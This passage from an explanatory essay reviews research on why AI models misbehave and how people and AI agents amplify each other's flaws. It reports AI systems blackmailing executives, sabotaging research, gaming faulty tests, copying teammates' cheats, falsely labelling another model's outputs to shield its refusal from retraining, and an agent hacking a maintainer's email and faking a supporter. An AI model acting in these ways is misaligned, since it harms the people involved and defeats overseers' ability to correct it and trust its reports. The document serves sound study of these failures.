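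A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to find the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered two versions of the reward explanation. Training meant to make Claude well-behaved might have accidentally encouraged blackmail, or training in other skills might have had bad side effects. They mostly blame a gap in Claude 4's safety training instead, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They think that when the model was given an email account and faced a crisis, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what pre-training had taught it to expect of an AI in such a story.

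Their first piece of evidence is a test in which the AI could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of calling it Claude. Its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on playing the character called Claude. The test is stronger evidence that the model stepped outside that character than of what it then fell back on, which might have been science fiction or habits from reward training.

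The team also changed how the model predicted AI characters would behave. They trained a base model on invented stories in which an AI behaves admirably, and then on ordinary chats. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the finished model misbehaved less in the tests than one trained without them.

Training on examples of good behavior worked better when the assistant in them explained its values. Claude Sonnet 4 originally misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an assistant did the right thing, and the rate fell only to 15%. They then had a model write new answers under instructions to think carefully about ethics, and removed those instructions before training on the answers. The assistant's actions in the new answers were as safe as before,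 but it also explained its values, and training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%.

One possible reason is that a good action is weak evidence about the character of the person who performed it. An employee might leave a colleague's secret alone because she thinks blackmail is wrong or because she hasn't thought of it, and an example that shows only her action is consistent with both. An example that also explains why she acted that way rules out most of the less trustworthy characters.

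An even more indirect method worked at least as well. The team trained the model on chats in which the assistant gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, and the AI itself was never under threat. Three million tokens of this advice achieved the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the tests. The result depended on the quality of the advice. In a final step, a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%.

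In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. Some of the stories showed what the team calls good "mental health", such as staying calm in a difficult conversation or handling self-criticism. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used these methods in every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, which never blackmailed in the original tests.

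### A remedy is not a cause

These experiments show that text can reduce harmful behaviour, but they do not prove that text caused it. A driving course might stop someone from speeding whether he picked up the habit from films or from being paid per delivery.

Kutasov and colleagues argue against the reward explanation. Their models, including the one that had read none of the special documents, behaved better as reinforcement learning went on. If reward training were the source of the problem, they reason, more of it should have made the models worse. But the tasks in that experiment were meant to make the model harmless, and the researchers themselves expected them to reduce misbehaviour. The result shows that this kind of reward training didn't cause the problem, but it doesn't settle whether reward training on programming or other long tasks could have led to blackmail.

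Kutasov and colleagues suspect science fiction in which computers turn on their crews, as HAL 9000 does in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Such text is mostly not about human conduct, but the method in the email test was human, since people were blackmailing each other over affairs long before they wrote about computers.

A small follow-up to the paperclip example suggests that a model can take on a villain's role without holding to it consistently. In *What secret goals does Claude think it has?*, a blogger repeated the experiment by Marks and colleagues that started the model's reasoning with a mention of its secret goal. In 100 attempts with each model, Claude Opus 4 mentioned paperclips 13% of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 18% of the time. Opus 4 gave absurd answers more often, such as turning things into cheese. The largest group of Opus 4.5's answers, at 38%, concerned manipulation or power,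 but the model also took back what it had written 58% of the time.

These answers look like role-play, because a system with one settled secret goal would probably not name a different goal on each attempt. However, a model that is only playing a villain can still send the email.

### Pre-training with and without stories about AI

Kutasov and colleagues started from models whose training text already included HAL. Tice and colleagues trained four fairly small models from scratch for *Alignment Pretraining*, so they could control what the training text said about AI. The first model was trained on ordinary text, and the second on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including fictional machines like HAL. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the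 other.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its own successor and can make the new system loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to the model. Some scenarios covered situations that appeared in the invented documents, and others did not.

| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, situations in the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
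|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 31% is good evidence that what people ordinarily write about AI makes a model's choices worse. The rise to 51% is less impressive than it looks, because a model choosing at random would make the bad choice half the time. The increase also didn't extend to situations the documents hadn't covered, whereas the benefit of good examples was far larger and did extend to them.

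Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training and a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model that had read about well-behaved AI still made the bad choice only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one that had read ordinary text. But the model with extra bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that a model that knows a kind of bad behaviour well may learn to avoid it more easily. Other ways of adding the bad documents did cause lasting harm, so the effect depends on more than how much a model reads about AI behaving badly.

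The experiment can't compare the effects of human writing and training for reward, because its post-training used example conversations and preferred answers rather than long tasks with a score. The experiment also varied only the training text about AI, and all four models were trained on text about human blackmailers, swindlers and tyrants.

### Desperate, calm and angry

Evidence about human conduct comes from inside a model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for traces of human emotions. They listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. Then they fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity. For each emotion they calculated:

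emotion vector = average activity in stories about that emotion − average activity across all the emotions

They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. The resulting vectors responded to meaning, not just emotional words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, although nothing else in the message changed.

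The vectors varied in much the same way as people's ratings of emotions, which differ mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotion is. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a study of human ratings, the main dimension in the model had a correlation of 0.81 with pleasantness, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the next had a correlation of 0.66 with intensity, or arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this very surprising, since much simpler programs might find a similar pattern in emotion words. The pattern shows that the model learned how people understand emotions, but they stress that it does not show that the model feels anything.

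Next, the team increased or reduced the activity of particular vectors, a technique called steering, and measured the effect on blackmail. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the results. The team used an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that blackmailed in 22% of runs. Activity of the "desperate" vector rose sharply as the model wrote that it had only seven minutes left and chose to threaten the executive.

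Increasing "desperate" made blackmail more common, and increasing "calm" made it rarer. When the researchers suppressed "calm", the model wrote in capital letters that the choice was between blackmail and death. Suppressing "nervous" also increased blackmail, as if the model had lost an inhibition. A moderate increase in "angry" led to more blackmail, but with a large increase the model told the whole company about the affair, so it had nothing left to threaten the executive with.

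The result for anger is evidence that the goal explanation is incomplete. An agent that was only calculating how to avoid replacement would keep its leverage, whereas a furious person might well throw it away. However, very strong steering might simply have disrupted the model's planning. The steering results also show only that these patterns can cause blackmail, not how much they contributed to the 22% of runs in which the model resorted to blackmail without steering.

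According to Anthropic, the emotion vectors come from pre-training. Later training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the "gloomy" and "reflective" vectors more active and the "enthusiastic" vector less active. The study therefore supports the view that models learn emotional patterns from human writing and that developers influence when a model uses them.

The Cambridge cosmologist Hiranya Peiris suggests in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) that the vectors may track situations rather than emotions. The model may represent something like "an agent that is running out of options", and this would activate the "desperate" vector because people describe such situations in emotional language. Peiris cites Anthropic's findings that in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, positive emotions made destructive actions more likely and negative ones made them less likely. That model's "satisfied"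 vector also rose even as it presented an incorrect proof.

Peiris proposes checking what the emotion vectors did when Mythos hid its actions. Anthropic had studied such episodes but hadn't reported this. If the vectors' activation didn't change, a monitor that watched for desperation would miss some of the most dangerous behaviour. The result would be less useful for explaining where the behaviour came from, because on either account the model could have learned from human writing that cornered people take extreme measures.

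### Harm that grows out of cheating

Human aims such as honesty and helpfulness have many sides and depend on circumstances. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that training has to compress them into something much simpler, such as a single score. A model can then learn to raise the score without doing what the score was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose developers reward a model whenever its program passes a set of tests. If honest work passes 40% of the time, and a trick that ends the program before the tests run passes 95% of the time, the training will favour the trick, even if the model has never read about a dishonest programmer.

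In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that learning to cheat on tests can lead AI models to much worse behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes how models that learned to cheat in programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their trainers' aims, although the training had rewarded only passing the tests.

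This is a case of emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues had demonstrated earlier in 2025 by training a model on examples of insecure code. Marks and colleagues recount that the model began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world. The training used by MacDiarmid and colleagues was closer to how companies train models, because the models earned rewards for their own cheating instead of copying examples that researchers had chosen. It was still somewhat artificial, since the prompt included hints about how to cheat.

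Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an openly available model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests that a correct program would fail. Afterwards they checked for unrelated misbehaviour. In one check, the model worked as a trading assistant and could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. In another, it could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that would detect misbehaviour.

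| Training | Learned to cheat? | Other misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tests | Yes | Clearly increased |
| Tests with the loopholes closed | No | Low |
| Faulty tests, and a prompt saying that cheating is acceptable here | Yes | About as low as in models that never cheated |
| Documents presenting cheating as acceptable, then faulty tests | Yes | Highest |

Other misbehaviour didn't increase in models that didn't cheat, including those that trained with the faulty tests but never discovered a trick. This is good evidence that reward training can create harmful tendencies that the model didn't show before.

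The prompt in the third row uses inoculation prompting. The model earned the same reward for the same cheating, but its behaviour did not become broadly worse. If reward alone explained the damage, a sentence about what the cheating meant should have made little difference. The model seems to have already associated unauthorised cheating with other wrongdoing, an association it probably learned from text.

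However, the association was hard to undo by training on text. For the fourth row, Jose and Stastny wrote about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The trained model's output endorsed cheating and defended it in debate. But once the model had learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. The documents may even have strengthened the link between cheating and misconduct.

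In a separate experiment, Jose and Stastny trained models on documents to create a new association between cheating and particular ethical opinions. Models that then learned to cheat adopted those opinions. Training on documents can therefore influence what a model learns from a reward, but it seems to be better at adding associations than at removing them.

This limits what one can conclude from *Teaching Claude Why*. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards it. Korbak and colleagues, whom Jose and Stastny cite, found that the effects of reading about well-behaved AI often didn't survive further training. This conflicts with more encouraging results from Anthropic and from Tice and colleagues, perhaps because the kind of later training differed.

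The evidence about cheating also has gaps. Jose and Stastny used one model and a small set of problems, and Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested. The evidence that cheating causes broad damage therefore looks stronger than the evidence that inoculation prompting prevents it.

### Christiano's warning

In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton argued that training gives a model an incentive to get a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

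Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on a public software site to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, hacked his email, and created a second identity that posed as an ordinary user and supported its request.

The case fits Christiano's account, since the agent treated a person as an obstacle to a result. But it doesn't rule out the other accounts. The agent was pursuing an assigned goal, and people were inventing fake supporters online long before AI did. One incident isn't enough to tell whether the agent learned the trick by reading about it or by being rewarded for similar tricks.

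Christiano also expects the problem to get harder. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he says that models can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. Training with better graders may therefore teach a model more about how it is graded. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises his view that fixing loopholes and improving graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

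His forecast rests on more than these experiments, which used weaker models and mostly invented situations. But the experiments support his starting premise that a scoring system can reward behavior its designers would reject.

### How the two sources could work together

The experiments on cheating suggest how reading and reward could produce a harmful character between them:

1. Pre-training teaches the model which kinds of conduct go together. In most writing, someone who secretly cheats is also more likely to lie and to cover it up.
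2. Reward training with a faulty score makes the model cheat.
3. On the persona account, the cheating is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is, so the model becomes more likely to act like a dishonest one.
4. In a new situation, such as the email test, that character does something that nobody ever rewarded.

The effect of inoculation prompting supports the third step, because the prompt changes what the cheating implies without changing the reward. If this account is right, this kind of harm depends on both human writing and training for reward, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage comes from each. Removing either could prevent it.

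Training for reward could be dangerous even if models learned nothing from fictional villains, so giving them better stories would not remove that danger. The models trained with the inoculation prompt still learned to cheat nearly every time, though they did not develop the other traits of a bad character. That habit is much safer in a model that writes small programs than in a far more capable system, which might interfere with its graders or deceive its supervisors simply because doing so raised its score.

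Human emotional patterns might contribute to the cheating. When Anthropic gave Claude programming tasks with impossible requirements, the "desperate" vector rose with each failure, peaked as the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat had passed the tests. Strengthening this vector led to more cheating, and strengthening the "calm" vector led to less. If the same thing happened during training, the reward would reinforce the cheating, and a reaction learned from human writing could become a habit. The experiments support separate parts of this sequence, but nobody has followed it from start to finish.

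The model also sometimes cheated in calm, methodical language while the researchers were increasing "desperate", so someone reading only its words would have seen no sign of pressure.

### What remained in 2026

By the summer of 2026, simple blackmail had become rare in the newest Claude models, but other failures remained. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six developers in simulated workplaces, looking for new kinds of misconduct. They found models that secretly sabotaged work, helped a user conceal fraud, falsely labelled another model's behaviour, and coached a hesitant employee to disclose confidential information. The researchers were searching for failures, so their results do not show how common these are in ordinary use.

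Apart from the help with fraud, these cases mostly began with an objection to harm. For example, the models that gave false labels did so to protect another model's refusal to do something they considered wrong, knowing that accurate labels would help train the refusal away. When the researchers reversed the consequences, so that false labels would help train it away, the models gave far fewer false labels.

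In this case, the models may have acted on values that their developers deliberately taught them, without the restraint that should go with those values. Neither stories about evil machines nor a badly designed reward score explains the behaviour very well. Human writing could also have contributed, since it is full of admiration for people who break rules in a good cause. Lynch and colleagues did not test where the behaviour came from. Helping with fraud looks more like ordinary obedience, and in some runs the same model recognised the fraud and refused.

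At least one incident took place outside a simulation. After a volunteer rejected an AI agent's contribution to widely used software, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. In 2025, Anthropic had said it knew of no real cases of an AI turning against people in this way.

Even the improvement on blackmail is partly uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed in the original scenario, but it did about 7% of the time when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. Sonnet 4.5 is one of two released models that Anthropic trained directly on scenarios resembling the test, so the 7% figure may not apply to later models, which learned from advice, constitutional documents and stories.

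## Do people and AI agents enlarge each other's flaws?

Marin-Llobet and colleagues predict a "vicious loop" in which bias passes from people's judgments to a model, back to people, and on to the next model. Whether the bias grows along the way depends on how much the model exaggerates it, how much people follow the model, and how much other influences correct people's judgments.

### How fast a bias could grow

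Suppose people rate one group of job applicants 10 points too low. A model that learns from their ratings overstates the bias by a factor a. People then move a share w of the way from their own rating towards the model's. After one round:

new bias = old bias × (1 + w(a − 1))

If a is 1.2, the model rates the group 12 points too low, 2 points lower than people do. If w is 0.3, people move 0.3 of that difference toward the model, and their bias grows from 10 points to 10.6. It grows by 6% each round and reaches 17.9 points after ten rounds, an increase of about 79%.

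Now suppose that outside correction, such as audits, lawsuits or good experiences with employees from that group, removes 10% of the bias each round. Each round then multiplies the bias by 1.06 × 0.9, or 0.954. After ten rounds it is 6.2 points, about 38% less than at the start. With these values of a and w, any correction above 5.7% a round stops the growth.

In this model, trusting the AI does not by itself increase people's bias. If the AI copies their bias exactly (a = 1), the bias stays the same however closely they follow the AI. If the AI has no bias (a = 0), people who move 30% of the way towards it each round lose 30% of their remaining bias each time.

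### Sad faces

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the most careful measurement, from a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the main experiment, 50 people saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, so an unbiased person would answer "sad" 50% of the time. The participants answered "sad" 53% of the time.

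The researchers trained an image-recognition network on the 5,000 answers. On new sets, it answered "sad" 65% of the time. Another 50 people first did the task alone and answered "sad" about 50% of the time. For the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. Their "sad" answers rose to an average of 56%, and to 61% in the last 50 sets. Copying cannot explain the increase, because Glickman and Sharot counted only the answers people gave before they saw the network's.

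When people took the network's place, those who had studied the first group's answers were not significantly more biased than that group, and they did not make the next group more biased either. People also changed their minds in 33% of disagreements with the network but only 11% with another person. Much of this difference came from the label. People changed their minds in 17% of disagreements when the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, and in 32% when they presented a person's answers as an AI's.

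The network exaggerated the human bias because its training data were noisy, since the human answers were right only 63% of the time. When the researchers trained the network on nearly perfect answers with the same 3-point bias, its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with that bias, it answered "sad" every time. Always answering "sad" is the most accurate strategy when 53% of the answers are "sad" and nothing else helps to predict them. A small human bias and a system trained to predict noisy answers as accurately as possible were therefore enough to produce the amplification.

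Two other experiments in the series measured how far people follow a biased system. In one, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, and one of the algorithms they worked with guessed about 25 points too high. The people's own estimates rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. In the other, people chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time at first. After they saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men, they chose him 38% of the time. The choices of people who saw abstract patterns instead did not change significantly.

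### Advice about whom to hire

People followed biased advice much more closely when they could see it as they decided. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people read résumés for 16 occupations. In each of 1,526 trials, a participant chose three of five candidates to interview. The résumés were similar in quality, but names and club memberships suggested the candidates' race. Some trials included recommendations from a simulated AI.

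People chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI recommendations or balanced ones. When the AI favoured one group, people chose that group up to 90% of the time. They also followed the AI when it went against common stereotypes, for example by favouring non-white candidates for high-status jobs. This suggests that they were deferring to the advice, not acting on a prejudice that the AI had strengthened.

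The averages from these experiments imply rough values for the quantities in the model.

| Experiment | How much the AI exaggerated people's bias (a) | Share of the way people moved (w) |
|---|---|---|
| Sad and happy faces | About 5 | 0.4 on average, 0.75 by the end |
| Moving dots | Researchers chose the AI's bias | 0.08 |
| Financial managers | Not measured | 0.11 |
| Hiring advice | Researchers chose the AI's bias | Close to 1 for a moderate bias, at most 0.8 for an extreme one |

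These values vary too much to support a forecast. With the average figures from the faces experiment, the bias would multiply by 2.6 each round. A bias of 3 points would then pass the maximum possible 50 points in the third round, so a or w would have to shrink along the way. Also, the network was a small image classifier, and a language model might exaggerate much less.

A larger gap in these experiments is that Glickman and Sharot did not train a new network on answers from the people whom the old one had influenced. They also don't know how long the influence lasts. People working alone lost most of their bias quickly. The first group answered "sad" 57% of the time in the first quarter of the task and 52% after that. The strength of such correction outside the laboratory is the least known quantity in the model.

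User ratings could lead people and AI products to worsen each other's flaws. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, in which flattery from AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair their conflicts. They nevertheless trusted and preferred the flattering AI. If developers train the next model on such preferences, they will reward flattery.

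### Models that prefer model-written text

A feedback loop can also form with fewer people involved. In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), language models chose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The models chose GPT-4's product advertisements 89% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. For films, the figures were 70% and 58%.

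The human comparison is weak because it involved only 13 research assistants. The models were also old by current standards, and models and people chose GPT-3.5's film summaries at about the same rate. But the gap between models and people was large for products, and it is hard to see how models could have learned a preference for AI-written text from people who didn't share it. Laurito and colleagues worry that people may have to pay for AI writing help to be judged fairly. If AI agents traded mostly with each other, the preference could also speed up gradual disempowerment.

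*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as both writers and evaluators. Eleven models wrote cover letters for the same 500 candidates, and nine of those models scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the evaluators were given only the letter, the most favoured writer gained 0.45 points on average. When they were also given the candidate's CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12. Some models still favoured their own letters, by up to 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no preference for its own. In the worst pairing of writers, about two of 25 well-qualified candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of which model wrote their letter.

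Pagan and colleagues trace these preferences mostly to style, such as how readable a letter is and how closely it matches the job advertisement. As with the faces, the distortion was smaller when the system had better information about what it was judging.

### Beliefs that become permanent

A feedback loop between people and AI could also entrench false beliefs. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) predict in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that people who learn from AI that also learns from them will eventually agree on false beliefs and hold them too confidently to change.

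In their formal model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number. Each person takes a new, imperfect measurement every round. The people never talk to each other, but the AI combines their opinions and reports the result back to them. λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's opinion, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. People make one mistake: they treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinion. The group locks in a false belief if:

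(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which an opinion's weight changes on a round trip from the AI to N − 1 people and back. Each person gives the AI's opinion weight λ₂, and the AI gives each person's opinion weight λ₁. If the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1, old opinions fade and new measurements bring everyone to the truth. With 100 people, λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.11, the product is 1.1, so old opinions gain 10% in weight on every trip and count about 117 times as much after 50 trips. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so they can't offset this growth, and the group becomes certain of a number that depends too much on its early errors.

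With millions of users, the condition looks easy to meet only if the AI's trust in each person stays the same as the group grows. If the AI averages 100 people's opinions, λ₁ is 0.01 and the product equals λ₂, so lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust in each individual tends to fall in larger groups. They add that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion would work against lock-in.

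They also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model playing people and another copy playing an authority that summarised their opinions. On all four topics, including population decline and a US Supreme Court justice's legacy, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and models may agree with each other more readily than people do.

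For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 ChatGPT conversations from a period of about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could study. A check that followed individual heavy users pointed the same way on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence. It also concerns what people wrote about, which could become less varied without anyone's beliefs becoming false.

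A permanent false belief could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Qiu and colleagues give slavery as an example of a harmful belief that a population might converge on. Suppose an AI trained on the opinions of a slave-owning society had become everyone's trusted adviser and kept slavery respectable for as long as civilisation lasted. That would fit Bostrom's class of existential catastrophe in which a technologically mature civilisation has a flaw it cannot fix. People today may unknowingly hold a moral belief that is just as bad.

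However, it is much easier to show that beliefs converge than that they will never change. People believed for well over a thousand years that the sun went round the earth, but they eventually gave the idea up. To be an existential risk, a false belief locked in by AI would have to concern something on which humanity's future depends, and survive new evidence, rival AI systems and everyone who could gain by exposing the error.

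### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's work, so flaws might spread among them without passing through people. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

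Most experiments used the model GPT-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was empty and there was no bad example to follow, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this first-round cheating to a sentence in the instructions saying that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

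Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each. Over the next rounds, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

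The habit did not always carry over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of the time for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

### When safety is nobody's job

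Honest agents can also do worse in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents.

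With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two weaker models. On the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, however, Mythos had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so greater ability did not always make teams worse.

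Srinivasan and colleagues blame diffusion of responsibility, the same failing as in the broken fire door example. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to notice that it would miss patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on the sepsis task. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the difference was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. The explanation worked less well for the news task. It also relies on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts, and that model knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its judgments.

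Agents that serve different people have further problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving everyone with a team with one agent for each user. The comparison covered 77 scenarios in which users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes.

The teams did worse in all four settings. In the computing budget setting, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result as a single agent and 30% as a team whose members could message each other. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

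### Human habits or ordinary incentives?

These failures resemble human ones, but the resemblance is weak evidence that the agents copied them from people. Vaid points out that people break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval, and suggests that the word "accepted" works as permission. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, even though the code was identical. But an agent that cared only about passing would react the same way, because it could infer from the label whether the trick works.

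Vaid also considers another explanation, that the record shows agents how to cheat. This is consistent with some agents copying cheats that had been rejected. Social influence may also play a role, since all 84 agents copied a cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, while 72 of 84 did so when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. That difference is small compared with the effect of seeing an accepted cheat at all.

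Diffusion of responsibility may have an even simpler cause in how work is divided. Unlike a bystander in the street who could help but doesn't, the programmers in the sepsis experiment each had an assigned part, and nobody had the job of checking the whole. Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within an assigned task can be sensible, since an agent that changes other people's work on its own initiative can also do harm. Any organisation that divides work this way risks leaving the whole unchecked, whatever its members learned from.

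Some failures came from the technology rather than from anything like a motive. In the group orders and bookings, agents nearly always sent a user's special request to the agent making the purchase, but that agent often went ahead before the message arrived.

Copies of one model can also fail because they are too similar. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide their requests between options, and could complete at most eight jobs. With a model called Sol, the groups completed an average of 6.0 jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised this to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. The different numbers seem to have helped the agents make different choices, which people rarely need help to do because no two people are exact copies.

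All the agents in these experiments had learned from human writing, so the experiments can't completely separate the two explanations. But they show that neither human writing nor the incentives make such failures inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5 also learned from human text and faced the same faulty tests, but it reported the fault in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain this.

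### What breaks a loop

People sometimes notice when an AI goes too far. Marin-Llobet and colleagues stress that participants in the hiring experiment resisted the most extreme recommendations, but the resistance was modest. When the AI recommended only white or only non-white candidates, people still chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand increased the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype for a job by 13%. A bias too small to notice may be more dangerous. In the dots experiment, people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

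Among agents, warnings worked well when they came before the cheat was officially approved. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat with no label. The number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, and to 2 after two warnings. But once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably make the sepsis teams safer, even when the instructions emphasised safety. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with authority to change any part of the program. Teams with both measures scored 32 points higher than ordinary teams and slightly higher than a single agent. A leader also helped the teams that shared a computing budget. For group orders and bookings, it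 was more useful to block the purchase until the agent had read its messages. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with this rule, Opus 5 teams honoured the special request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in a rerun without it. These fixes need someone who controls the whole system, and there may be no such person when agents meet on the open internet.

Accurate AI can improve people's judgment. In the dots experiment, people who worked with the accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, again measured on answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's. *Better Together* (2025) reports a larger benefit in recruitment. The share of finalists who passed the final interview was about 20 percentage points higher when employers chose them using information from AI interviews than when employers relied on résumés. That result does not measure whether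 the selection was fair to every group.

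## Would human-like flaws survive greater ability, and could they cause a catastrophe?

A flaw in today's models threatens humanity's future only if it persists in much more capable ones. Developers mostly train models to perform well rather than deciding trait by trait what to keep, so what happens to a trait depends largely on how it affects performance.

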